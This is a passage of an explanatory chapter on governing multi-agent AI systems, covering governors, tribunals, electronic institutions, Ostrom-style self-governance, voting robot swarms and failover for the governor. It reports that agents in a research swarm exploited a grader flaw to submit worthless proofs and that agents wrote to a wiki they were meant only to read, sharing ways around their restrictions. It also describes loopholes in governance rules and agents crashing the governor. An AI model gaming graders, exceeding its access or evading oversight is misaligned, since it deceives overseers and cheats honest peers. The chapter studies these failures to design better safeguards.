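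A graph for the shared service could have two states:

- **Good standing.** A detected breach puts the agent on notice.
- **On notice.** A further detected breach costs the agent a fine of 4. After ten rounds without one, it returns to good standing.

If the governor detects half of all breaches, an agent on notice expects to lose 2 by overdrawing and gain only 1.8, so it complies. But an agent in good standing faces no such loss, so it can overdraw until the governor catches it, which takes two rounds on average, then comply for ten rounds and start again.

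If all thirty agents do this, each overdraws in two rounds out of twelve. The population loses 20 per round, compared with 120 without governance. A fine for the first breach would deter these agents too, but it would also punish honest mistakes. A designer should check every loop in a governance graph for profitable routes like this one.

The Cournot experiment covered six combinations of models, some of which paired models from different providers. The graph made severe collusion much rarer and lowered the average severity rating from 3.1 to 1.8. The prompt-only prohibition failed, which suggests that the agents responded more to the consequences than to the rule itself.

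A judge's job is easier in a simulation than in a real market, however. Researchers who build a market know its demand and the firms' costs, so they can calculate how much competing firms would produce. A real authority has to estimate that amount, and a firm that produces less may be colluding or may have a broken machine.

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can depend strongly on how it handles evidence. In its simulated mining settlement, saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, the face collapses days later, and a tribunal has to determine the cause. The inhabitants and the tribunal in this part of the study were simple programs that used no language models.

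In one version, the tribunal did not look closely at a face that people already believed was failing. In 107 cases of real sabotage, it blamed an innocent cause or person 44 times. Marsden and colleagues then added a rule to record the reading that each warning replaced, so the tribunal could recognise a sudden overnight change. False attributions fell from 44 to 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75. The other 28 cases remained unexplained in both versions.

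The tribunal also made mistakes when it filled gaps in the evidence with the inhabitants' beliefs. With no readable tool marks, it made false attributions in 60 of 102 cases. When it had no access to those beliefs either, it left all 102 cases unexplained and so made no false attributions. A judge that must always reach a verdict would probably do badly under such conditions.

A judge can still use testimony, but should distinguish between people who saw the offence and people who only have an opinion about it. When Marsden and colleagues added a truthful witness who had seen the sabotage, the tribunal named the right saboteur in 16 of 107 cases where it had previously named nobody, and the witness's evidence led to no false accusations.

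The tribunal's failures were hard to notice from outside. When the researchers corrupted the records behind its warnings, false attributions rose from 4 to 39 out of 102, but the number of verdicts stayed the same and one indicator of the tribunal's health even improved. Only an internal measure, the count of sudden alarms, revealed the problem. These figures come from a single artificial world and may not carry over to other judges, but operators can still take from them the lesson to test a judge on cases with known answers.

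### One law, many local controllers

A governor can also apply its rules through many small controllers, although the first three designs are easy to picture as one central machine. Researchers developed this idea for *electronic institutions*, software platforms that define what the agents on them may do.

Esteva and colleagues presented a system of this kind, AMELI, in 2004. It places a controller between each agent and the rest of the institution, and every message the agent sends must pass through it. The designer divides the institution into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and specifies which messages each role can send at each point. In an auction, for example, the controller can reject a bid from an agent that hasn't registered as a buyer. Esteva and colleagues call these controllers "governors", although the controllers only apply rules the designer wrote. Separate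 managers track what happens in each scene.

Minsky and Ungureanu described a more decentralised method in 2000, in *Law-Governed Interaction*. Each controller makes its decisions from the law, the message and its own agent's record. A message from agent A to agent B goes through four steps:

1. A passes the message to its controller.
2. The controller applies the law to the message and to A's record. It may forward, change or block the message, and it updates the record.
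3. B's controller checks that the message comes from a genuine controller under the same law.
4. B's controller applies the law to the arriving message and to B's record, then decides whether to deliver it.

Suppose the law allows each of the thirty agents on the shared service 10 requests a minute and lets them give requests away. If agent A gives 3 to agent B, A's controller lowers its allowance to 7 and B's controller raises its allowance to 13. The total stays at 300 without any machine having to add it up.

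Execution is decentralised but authority is central, as with the heating cap that the owner copied into forty flats. The controllers have no discretion, since each produces the same decision as a single server would, given the same law, message and record. If the agents voted on the law, the same controllers could enforce it under distributed governance with no software changes.

Local controllers work badly for rules that depend on the whole population. Suppose the service can handle only 100 requests at once. No controller has the current total, so the law has to limit each agent to a fixed share of three requests. A busy agent must then wait even when the others are idle. A central counter would avoid this waste, but every request would again depend on one machine.

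The policy engine in *Runtime Governance* has the same difficulty with information barriers, which stop agents on one side of a company from using the other side's secrets. An engine can enforce such a barrier only if it has access to the shared record $\Sigma$. Kyvvu's implementation lets different parts of the system briefly hold different versions of this record, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once.

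The agents must also be unable to tamper with the controllers. A tenant who runs a controller on a home computer could alter it and report that it still follows the law. The operator therefore has to run the controllers itself or pay for a way to certify those that others run.

Changing the rules while agents are running is another complication. According to Oesterle and colleagues, the original electronic institutions fixed their rules before the agents started, while later "autonomic" versions could revise them during operation. A central governor could use this ability to learn better rules and send them to the local controllers. But until every controller had the update, some agents would be under the old rules and others under the new ones. Under *Law-Governed Interaction*, controllers with different versions of the rules would not recognise each other's messages as coming from the same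 group.

### Does a governor improve behaviour or only constrain it?

A designer also needs to know how rules affect the quality of the agents' work, because blocking a bad action doesn't make an agent choose a good one. Johnson and Naimi (2026) measured this effect on a healthcare administration benchmark in *When Agent Governance Helps*. Their main test added an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters to the agent's prompt, and they did not use a separate governor.

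The benchmark has three types of task. In prior authorisation, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilisation management, it reviews such requests for the insurer. In care management, it plans and arranges a patient's care. The table shows how the procedure changed the average score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
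|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.056 | −0.248 | – |
| Kimi 2.7-code | +0.056 | −0.021 | −0.188 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.014 | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| gpt-oss 120B | +0.028 | −0.034 | – |
| Qwen3.6 35B | −0.114 | +0.077 | – |

The procedure helped Claude Opus 4.8 more clearly than GPT-5.6 Sol. It raised the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.8 completed from 24% to 40% in prior authorisation and from 8% to 16% in utilisation management. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it made almost no difference to the average scores, and the number of care management tasks completed fell from 6 to 2 out of 24.

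Johnson and Naimi argue that scores fall because a long procedure uses up capacity the model needs for the task. The results for Qwen fit this explanation. Across two types of task, its average score fell from 0.431 to 0.393 with the full procedure, but rose to 0.590 with a single sentence telling it to check that its changes had been saved. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, had the largest loss in the table. Each comparison used only 5 to 25 tasks, most of them attempted once, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

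The wording of a rule can also cause harm. In some cases a tool recommended submitting a request even though something disqualified it. One model always overrode the recommendation, while another always followed it. Johnson and Naimi traced part of the problem to their own procedure, which pushed agents to bring every case to a conclusion. Giving the agent permission to override the tool had not helped, but when they rewrote the relevant paragraph to treat refusing, escalating and gathering more information as equally good outcomes, the score on the most stubborn of these tasks rose from 0 to 1.

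More specific guidance helped Opus 4.8 further. For each case, Johnson and Naimi gave it a description of what a complete result should contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. It then completed 68% of the prior authorisation tasks in a single attempt. When they removed the case-specific facts but kept the general guidance, it completed 48%. They had refined those facts on the same 25 tasks, so the facts may help less on new tasks.

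These experiments measure how well agents perform tasks, not whether they break rules for their own gain, so the null results don't contradict the large effect in *Institutional AI*. They are still a reason not to assume that more rules will make agents work better.

A separate governor's checks run outside the model, so they don't have to take up space in the prompt. Marsden and colleagues tested such a governor in a second part of their settlement study. Agents had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore, and a central ledger checked every action against the true state of the world before accepting or refusing it. The researchers removed parts of the agents' programs, stopped and restarted them, replaced them with a language model, and fed them false information.

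Five properties held in every run. The settlement had only one accepted history, every invalid action was refused with a reason, and agents could recover their duties from the ledger. The ledger also never accepted the same work twice and never accepted a false claim that a duty was complete. The runs did not really test the last property, since none of the 2,581 claims by the language-model agents was false.

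The governor protected the settlement's records, but the agents could still perform terribly. In one experiment, they heard about a pile of ore that didn't exist. Those that trusted the source made about 900 attempts to use the ore in each simulated week, while those that distrusted the source made none. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts, but the trusting agents never corrected their belief.

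The design depends heavily on whether agents can use a refusal. When another agent had reserved a resource, the settlement's original agents tried to take it 39 to 42 times per run, while the language-model agents tried one to three times. Marsden and colleagues don't know whether the language model understood the refusals or just acted at a different pace. Clearer explanations don't always help. The original agents completed 16 accepted actions per run when refusals gave a specific reason and 24 when they received only a general failure signal. The researchers could not identify the cause of this difference.

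The ledger did help agents that had lost their memory. When the researchers stopped the original agents partway through their work and restarted them, the agents recovered their duties from the ledger and completed a valid action within twenty simulated minutes of the shutdown. The language-model agents, which had no memory of their own after a restart, also resumed work without duplicating any of it.

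Marsden and colleagues never ran the settlement without the ledger, so they can't say how much it improved the overall outcome. They also didn't reward any agent for finding a way around it, so it is unclear how well such a governor would hold up against agents that try.

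## Designing governance carried out by the agents themselves

The best-known guide to designing distributed governance comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on people. She studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan, the United States and elsewhere that managed shared resources without privatising them or handing them to a central authority. In 1990 she identified eight principles behind the institutions that lasted, and designers can use these principles as a checklist.

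| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for thirty agents on a shared service |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A membership list shows which agents may send requests |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Quotas shrink when the service slows down |
| 3. Collective choice | The agents vote on the quotas |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | Members take turns checking the request log |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first breach brings a short suspension, and repeated breaches bring expulsion |
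| 6. Fast, cheap conflict resolution | An agent can appeal if a faulty counter overstated its use |
| 7. Freedom from outside interference | The owner of the service does not overrule the vote |
| 8. Nested layers | Each service has its own group, and the groups jointly manage the network they share |

Ostrom also sorted rules into three levels. *Operational* rules cover daily use, such as the size of each quota. *Collective-choice* rules cover how the group sets and changes the operational ones. *Constitutional* rules determine who can write the collective-choice rules, and how. Lower-level rules are easier to change. The higher levels stay fixed while members argue about a lower one, which keeps members' expectations of each other stable.

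### Turning the principles into executable rules

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), wrote the first six principles as rules that a computer can execute, using the Event Calculus, a logic that tracks which facts are true at each moment. For example, admitting an agent makes it a member until another event ends its membership.

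The rules separate what an agent can physically do from what it has permission to do and what it has the *power* to do. An agent has the power to do something if its action changes the institution's records. Anyone can send in a vote, but only a member's vote changes the count. The power to request resources has three conditions:

$$\text{power to request} \;\leftarrow\; \text{member} \;\wedge\; \text{no request yet this round} \;\wedge\; \text{sanction level} = 0$$

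A request from any other agent has no effect. Some members also hold offices. The *head* runs ballots, allocates resources and imposes sanctions, the *gatekeeper* admits new members, and the *monitor* reports both the state of the resource and anyone who takes too much. Suppose agent C is the head, agent B is the monitor and agent A is an ordinary member. One of Pitt and colleagues' examples, with numbers added, runs like this:

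1. C opens a ballot on how to share the resource. A and B vote to replace the current queue with a ration of 5 units each.
2. C closes the ballot and declares the result, which changes the allocation rule.
3. A requests 8 units, and C allocates 5.
4. A takes 8 anyway.
5. B reports the breach, and C raises A's sanction level to 1, so A can no longer make requests.
6. C later resets the level to 0, but A's offence stays on record. If A takes too much again, its level rises to 2 and the group may expel it.

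The members can make their institution more tolerant by raising the threshold for expulsion. They can also choose whether an officer decides on expulsions alone or must hold a vote first.

Step 4 has the same limit as the boiler example. The rules determine only what A is entitled to, so the group also needs a mechanism that responds to the group's records.

In simulations, Pitt and colleagues found that Ostrom's principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. They also used the simulations to study how much enforcement is worthwhile, given how the members behave. They concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The simulation contained no outside authority that could have interfered, so the seventh principle held by default, and Pitt and colleagues left the eighth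 to later work.

The model also keeps the head's position fixed. The rules oblige the head to declare the true result of a ballot, but the model includes no way for members to replace a head that lied. A real group would need one, since the head also appoints the monitor and the gatekeeper.

### A swarm that noticed cheating but could not stop it

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which describes language-model agents that objected to cheating without having any of these powers. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a swarm collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating.

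In one experiment, 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple problems to unsolved ones. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets software check each step, and an automatic grader accepted or rejected them. Every accepted proof went straight into a library that all the agents could read. The problem then locked permanently, so only the first solver got credit.

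The agents could also post on a public board, message each other privately and send complaints through a feedback channel. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it and give no credit.

Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the swarm genuinely solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes, or one every 92 seconds. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the grader that let worthless proofs through. Other agents found those proofs in the library and learned the method from them. Within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, one every 48 seconds. The agents fell into four groups.

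| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the prohibition and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

All the agents ran on the same model, so choosing a more honest model would not have been a simple way to screen out the cheats. However, the agents had different mathematical personas and came across different messages and proofs.

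The converts changed their minds partly because the cheats went unpunished. One agent saw the grader accept its peers' false proofs and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". In the earlier deterrence formula, the agent's estimate of $q$, the chance of detection, had fallen to zero, so no penalty would be large enough to deter it.

Honest work was also no longer rewarded. An agent could work on a genuine proof and lose the problem to a cheat that had put in a fraction of the effort, and the permanent lock prevented it from winning the problem back. Some agents tried to compete honestly, lost several problems this way and gave up. As the pool of problems shrank, one agent that had switched to cheating wrote that it needed to cheat faster.

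The whistleblowers protested in several ways. An agent named prover-beta examined the library, worked out what had happened and warned three peers in private. It filed reports asking for disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. Prover-rho ran its own test to confirm the flaw but did not exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Other agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes to the grader.

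None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the feedback channel during the run, and although the agents monitored and judged one another, they had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. The boycott may even have helped the cheats, since an honest agent that stops working leaves them more problems to take.

The 24% figure may overstate how many agents would object in ordinary work, because an agent may behave better when it suspects a test. Prover-phi, which demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems, suspected that the whole exercise was a test of the agents' alignment.

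### A broken grader or a missing institution?

The simplest explanation, and a strong one, is that the grader had a bug that somebody should have fixed. Software can check formal proofs far more reliably than most other work, and the swarm produced genuine proofs until one agent found the flaw. A sound grader would have blocked this method of cheating however many agents tried it.

Paglieri and colleagues reject this reading. The Next Web reports their argument that repairing graders becomes a cat-and-mouse game in which the exploiters are faster and more persistent. The behaviour also appeared in independent runs, so it was not a one-off. They treat the shared library as a commons in Ostrom's sense, and The Indian Express quotes their recommendation to adopt "graduated sanctioning and collective-choice rules".

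They also want agents to have open channels that people can monitor, because agents without legitimate channels tend to improvise hidden ones. Other agents discovered the cheating through the same library and messages that had spread it. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, although they were only supposed to read from the web. Clark reports that they left about 18,000 posts, in which they pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Their activity collapsed a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

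Fixing the grader is the better remedy where a reliable grader is possible. It is a form of regimentation and works even on agents that don't care about their reputation. But many tasks have no reliable grader. If 100 agents were reviewing medical literature, software could not easily tell a careful summary from an invented one, so agents that noticed the fraud would be much more valuable.

The case is weaker evidence that peers should hold the power to punish. The swarm never had that power, so its failure doesn't show how well the agents would have used it. An organiser who read the complaints could have paused the run within minutes, and many of the whistleblowers asked the organisers to disqualify cheats and reopen the problems. The case supports giving someone the power to act on complaints, whether a governor or the agents themselves. Letting several agents earn credit for the same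 problem would also have reduced the pressure on honest agents to cheat.

Letting the agents remove proofs by majority vote might not have saved the library either. If only the agents that knew about the flaw voted, the 24 whistleblowers would outvote the 14 cheats. If the rule required a majority of the whole swarm, the whistleblowers would have to persuade 27 of the 62 agents that had noticed nothing, while new false proofs arrived every 48 seconds. A rule that let any three agents freeze a proof would be fast enough, but the cheats could use it to freeze honest work.

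### Robots that vote each other out

The robots that Zakir and colleagues designed to estimate how much of a floor is white have one of the powers that DeepMind's agents lacked, because they can expel a member. A removal works as follows:

1. Every 500 seconds, each robot checks the others' recent estimates for signs of faults or lies.
2. A robot that suspects another proposes a vote. Voting begins when half of the swarm, and at least five robots, have made a proposal.
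3. Each eligible robot submits a list of suspects. The founding robots can always vote, while newcomers must first complete their probation.
4. When voting closes, a program on the shared record removes every robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it.
5. The removed robot's tokens, which robots need in order to submit estimates, go to the robots that voted against it.

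Step 5 rewards robots for enforcing the rules, which is one way to deal with second-order free-riding. It also rewards them for expelling an honest robot, so the incentive helps only while honest robots control the vote. The timing would not have suited the DeepMind swarm, which would have completed only about three of these checks before the cheats took every problem.

In principle, each robot can keep its method of spotting suspects private, so an attacker can't tune its lies as precisely as it could against a known method. An older system's threshold was public. It accepted any estimate within 0.10 of the swarm's average, so Zakir and colleagues programmed some robots to lie by only 0.09.

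The researchers ran three simulated experiments, each starting with 12 robots and lasting an hour. Some faulty robots always reported that the floor had no white tiles, while others told the small lies just described. The table shows the results when newcomers had to contribute ten estimates before voting.

| Starting swarm | New arrivals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 honest, 4 faulty | Three per removal, each with a 50% chance of being faulty | With small lies, about a third of the swarm stayed faulty, but its estimate stayed within 5 percentage points of the truth |
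| 12 honest | Some on a schedule and two per removal, all faulty | The faulty share rose as high as 80%, then fell below a third |
| 12 honest | Some on a schedule and two per removal, each with a 50% chance of being faulty | The swarm almost doubled, and robots telling small lies nearly disappeared |

In the second result, the swarm could recover despite being 80% faulty because most of the faulty robots had not yet earned a vote. A designer can therefore admit many untrusted members as long as trusted members keep control of the vote. The test was also less severe than a continuing attack would be, since the researchers stopped adding faulty robots for the last 15 minutes.

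In the second experiment, when newcomers needed only one estimate before voting, faulty robots made up as much as 100% of the swarm and voted out honest founders. Only the founders could add entries to the shared record, so the record could stall once they were gone. If it did, the swarm could no longer remove anyone.

The detection method also harmed honest robots. It treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots measuring the same floor come to agree too. Language-model agents could easily have the same problem, because several honest agents running on the same model may give almost the same answer.

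Zakir and colleagues repeated the second experiment with physical robots, starting with eight in a one-square-metre arena. The size of the swarm changed much as it did in matching simulations. They ran each of the four settings only once, so the experiment shows that the procedure can work on real hardware but provides little evidence of how reliably it does.

The design lacks some of the features on Ostrom's list. Expulsion is the only penalty, and a robot expelled by mistake cannot appeal. Because the detection methods are private, an expelled robot may also be unable to find out what it did wrong.

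The robots' self-governance is also limited, because they vote only on removals. The designers decide how many robots join, and they fixed the quorum, the length of the vote and the waiting period for newcomers. Zakir and colleagues call this "operational governance without constitutional governance". They suggest that future swarms could change such rules by a large majority, with a delay before each change takes effect so that people or robots could stop a malicious one.

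### Agents that write their own contracts

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a more ambitious system for agents with many different owners. The agents make rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge what went wrong. Each rule is a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that runs as written and that anyone can read. Ruan and Zhang argue that this lets people inspect the rules even when they can't follow the agents' reasoning. A proposal becomes a rule in six stages:

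1. **Proposal.** At least five agents sponsor a plan.
2. **Deliberation.** A clerk agent publishes performance data and takes a straw poll, then the agents debate for up to three rounds in random order.
3. **Vote.** At least 60% of the agents must take part. Each has one vote and ranks all the proposals.
4. **Constitutional check.** Software rejects a plan that exceeds its budget, needs skills no agent has, breaks the separation of powers or contains inconsistent steps.
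5. **Drafting.** Another clerk agent fills in a contract template with the terms of the plan.
6. **Verification.** Software compares the contract with the approved plan, term by term, and rejects any mismatch.

In Ruan and Zhang's method, agents rank the proposals, and the winner is the one that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose 12 agents rank three plans A, B, C, another 10 rank them C, B, A, and the last 8 rank them B, C, A. If the agents voted only for their favourite, A would win with 12 votes. With the ranking method, B wins because it beats A by 18 to 12 and C by 20 to 10. This makes it harder for a minority to win when its opponents split their votes.

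The full rankings also help detect voting blocs, since agents that secretly coordinate tend to submit similar lists. The robots' collusion test used the same logic, which might fail here for the same reason.

Most of what the agents legislate would count as orchestration under the definitions used earlier, because their contracts divide a project into tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. The agents have much less say over the limits on their own conduct. Humans write the rules on how the agents vote, how the system measures their reputations and how large a deposit they must risk. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the agents do not control the rules by which others evaluate them.

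Enforcement relies on humans too. Every agent has a registered owner, who loses money if the agent misbehaves. A panel of at least five people can freeze an agent, order a sanction or amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang claim that the design satisfies Ostrom's seventh principle because no outsider can override the agents' contracts. This claim is hard to reconcile with the panel's power to stop agents from carrying out those contracts.

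Ruan and Zhang planned to test the system with 200 simulated agents, 15% of them adversarial, which would share a resource pool and complete ten stages of work over 200 rounds. They would compare four conditions, with ten runs of each:

- no rules
- rules in the agents' prompts
- rules in contracts
- contracts with financial incentives and simulated human judges

Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, including a bloc of five that vote identically, and remove 20 agents with good reputations. They predicted that the full system would complete at least eight of the ten stages and that ungoverned agents would complete fewer than four.

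The April 2026 version of AgentCity reports no results because the experiments were still in progress. A pilot with five agents showed only that the set-up was workable. AgentCity is therefore a detailed proposal whose claims about cooperation and growth are hypotheses.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement would help. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Dante that repeated Ostrom's resource experiments with five language-model agents. The agents achieved 100% of the possible gains when they had agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only talk. Ruan and Zhang also cite research in which people complied more with rules they had made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside.

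Their own experiment would not show whether agents share that preference. It compares contracts with prompts, so contracts could do better solely because they are enforced more strongly. A clearer test would impose contracts written by one group of agents on another group. If both groups complied equally well, having a legislature would not have improved compliance, although its members might still know better than an outsider which rules suit the work.

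AgentCity also needs several things from outside: a public blockchain, a human-written constitution, human judges and four kinds of clerk agent that the design assumes are trustworthy. One kind of clerk checks identities and another drafts the contracts, so a compromised clerk could do serious damage. With the default settings, the system would pay out about \$98,700 a month and take in \$51,000 until humans adjusted the fees or payments.

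Ostrom's three levels make it easier to compare how much the agents control in each design.

| Design | Applying the rules | Changing the rules | Deciding how rules can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt and colleagues | Members that hold offices | Members, by vote | Designers |
| Zakir and colleagues | Robots, by vote | Designers | Designers |
| Ruan and Zhang | Software, with human judges | Agents for work contracts, humans for the rest | Humans |

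In all three, people control the top level. This is not necessarily a defect, because it lets them limit what the agents can vote for. But somebody must have the authority to write the founding rules, which is much easier for the owner of a robot swarm to establish than for strangers on the internet.

### Norms on open forums

On an open forum, agents from thousands of owners meet without having agreed on a constitution. The best-known example is Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700, or 12%, were active during the period Yee and Sharma studied. Yee and Sharma reported that agents had begun to specialise in different roles and that norms were forming. When agents tried to solve tasks together, they succeeded 6.7% of the time.

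These findings are about how norms form, not how they are enforced. Agents may adopt the same habits by copying each other, as they did in the naming game, without objecting to those that behave differently. To measure enforcement, a study would need to count how often agents object to a breach and how often the offender then stops. It would also need to separate agents that object on their own initiative from those whose owners told them to. The DeepMind swarm is more informative on these points because its instructions forbade cheating but did not ask agents to report it. Nearly a quarter of the agents objected, but the cheating continued until the problems ran out.

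Ruan also assessed the institutions around OpenClaw, the agent software whose users populate Moltbook. He looked for public evidence of 64 functions that a working society needs, according to a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. At most 19% were present, and most of those were technical infrastructure. He found almost no active governance and no coordination between the existing institutions. The score depends heavily on the choice of theory, and a forum might manage with far fewer than 64 functions. But the ecosystem has already had failures that better governance might have limited, including a leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook and an attack that spread 1,184 malicious add-ons for agents.

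Ruan recommends building the missing institutions now, while the ecosystem is still simple. He concedes that some agents will try to get around any institution, so institutions cannot rely on voluntary compliance. On an open forum, objections from other agents have little force unless the platform's operator is willing to remove the offender or lets the agents do so.

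## Protecting against the failure of the governor

Even groups that govern themselves usually depend on something they don't run, such as a platform operator, an identity registry or an automatic grader. Like any governor, it can stop working, make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and each of these failures needs different protection.

| Failure | Example in the apartment block | What protects against it |
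|---|---|---|
| The governor stops | The server that applies the heating cap crashes | Spare copies, and a rule for what the agents do in the meantime |
| The governor errs | A faulty sensor leads it to charge a flat that kept to the cap | A second check that uses different evidence, and a right of appeal |
| Someone takes the governor over | A tenant's agent gets the administrator's password and raises its own cap | Other controls that don't rely on the same password or software |

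An outage is usually easy to notice, because requests go unanswered. A governor that errs or obeys an intruder still answers, so everything may look normal. The tribunal in the simulated mining settlement, for example, issued as many verdicts with corrupted records as with sound ones. (A governor that deliberately exploits its members may be working exactly as its owner intends, which is a separate problem.)

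### What the agents do during an outage

A population *fails closed* if the agents stop when the governor is down, and *fails open* if they carry on without it. Electric door locks involve the same choice. In a power cut, a fire exit should unlock, but a medicine store should stay locked.

The better choice depends on whether stopping the agents for an hour does more damage than letting them run without rules for that hour. Suppose each round on the shared service with thirty agents lasts an hour. Stopping all the agents loses the 300 they would have earned. Letting them continue loses at most 120, even if they all overdraw, so the service should fail open.

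Suppose the agents can also delete records, and each ungoverned hour carries a 0.1% chance of a deletion that causes 500,000 in damage. This adds 500 to the expected loss, for a total of 620 per hour, so stopping the agents is better. Blocking only deletions during an outage, and leaving ordinary requests open, would be better still, because it would bring the expected loss back to 120 per hour.

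Failing open is therefore better when the possible harm is small, slow or easy to reverse, and failing closed is better when it is permanent or spreads faster than people can respond. The choice also depends on how long the outage lasts. An apartment block can go without heating for an hour but not for a whole night in January, so its boiler needs a fixed schedule to fall back on.

Outages can be deliberate. If the population fails open, an agent that wants to break a rule has a reason to crash the governor first. If it fails closed, one agent can stop all the others by flooding the governor with requests. Limiting how many requests each agent can send makes both attacks harder.

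A gatekeeper fails closed unless someone builds a way around it, because every action waits for its approval. A judge or monitor fails open by default, because it examines the agents' conduct only after they act. To make a monitor fail closed, the operator has to make the agents' environment check that the monitor is running and halt the agents if it isn't.

Distributed governance can stop working too. AgentCity, for example, requires 60% of agents to take part in a vote, or 18 in a population of 30. If 13 of the 30 rely on the same company's model and that company has an outage, the remaining 17 can't pass a new rule.

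### How much extra copies help

A governor that is down 1% of the time is absent for about 88 hours a year. Suppose the operator runs three copies, and any two can make a decision. The population is then without a governor only when at least two copies are down. If each copy is down with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p$ at 0.01, this comes to 0.0298%, or about 2.6 hours a year.

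The calculation assumes that nothing takes down several copies at once. In practice, they may use the same cloud provider, receive the same faulty update or rely on the same security certificate, which expires for all of them at midnight. Reliability engineers often use a *common-cause model* for this, which splits each copy's failures into two parts. A share $\beta$ hits every copy together, and the rest happen independently. For three copies, the chance of having no working majority is then approximately

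$$\beta p + 3\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of failures are shared, the first term contributes 8.8 hours a year and the second adds 2.1, for a total of about 11.

| Copies, deciding by majority | Time without a governor, all failures independent | Time without a governor, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 3 | 2.6 hours | 11 hours |
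| 5 | 5 minutes | 8.8 hours |

Adding copies cannot bring the last column below 8.8 hours, because extra copies don't prevent shared failures. Moving one copy to another provider may reduce downtime more than adding two copies. If the move halved the proportion of shared failures to 5%, three copies would be unavailable for about 6.7 hours a year, less than five copies at the original 10%. The 10% is only an example, and an operator can estimate the real figure from its record of past outages.

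Requiring more copies to agree makes the governor harder to take over but less available. If any one of three independent copies could approve an action, an attacker would need to control only one, but the governor would be unavailable for only about 32 seconds a year. If all three had to approve, an attacker would need to control all three, but the governor would be unavailable for about 260 hours a year. Majority voting is a compromise between the two.

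Copies of the same program protect mainly against outages. If a rule is wrong, all three copies will apply it, and an intruder who finds a flaw in one copy can exploit it in the others. In the common-cause model, $\beta$ is close to 1 for such failures. Protecting against them requires governors that differ from each other.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so governors built on different models may still fail in the same way.

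*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on the other, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

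Two models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did two highly accurate models from different companies. A designer who chooses the best available model as governor and a competitor's best model to check it may therefore end up with a checker that makes errors similar to the governor's.

Shared errors also affect how models judge each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Models used as judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A governor may overlook the mistakes that agents built on its own model are most likely to make. The risk is smaller if the governor checks the agents' claims against outside evidence, such as a meter reading, instead of its own opinion.

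Appealing against a ban to several language-model judges may help an agent less than it seems to, because the judges may not reach their decisions independently. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of this agreement was error.

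A simple formula gives the value of correlated votes. Suppose $n$ judges are equally likely to err, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of their average error is $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$ times that of a single judge. For $m$ independent judges, it would be $1/m$ times. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

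Three papers from 2026 estimate this number for panels of language-model judges: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and *SynthAVE*, which uses language models to check product labels.

| Source | Judges on the panel | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |

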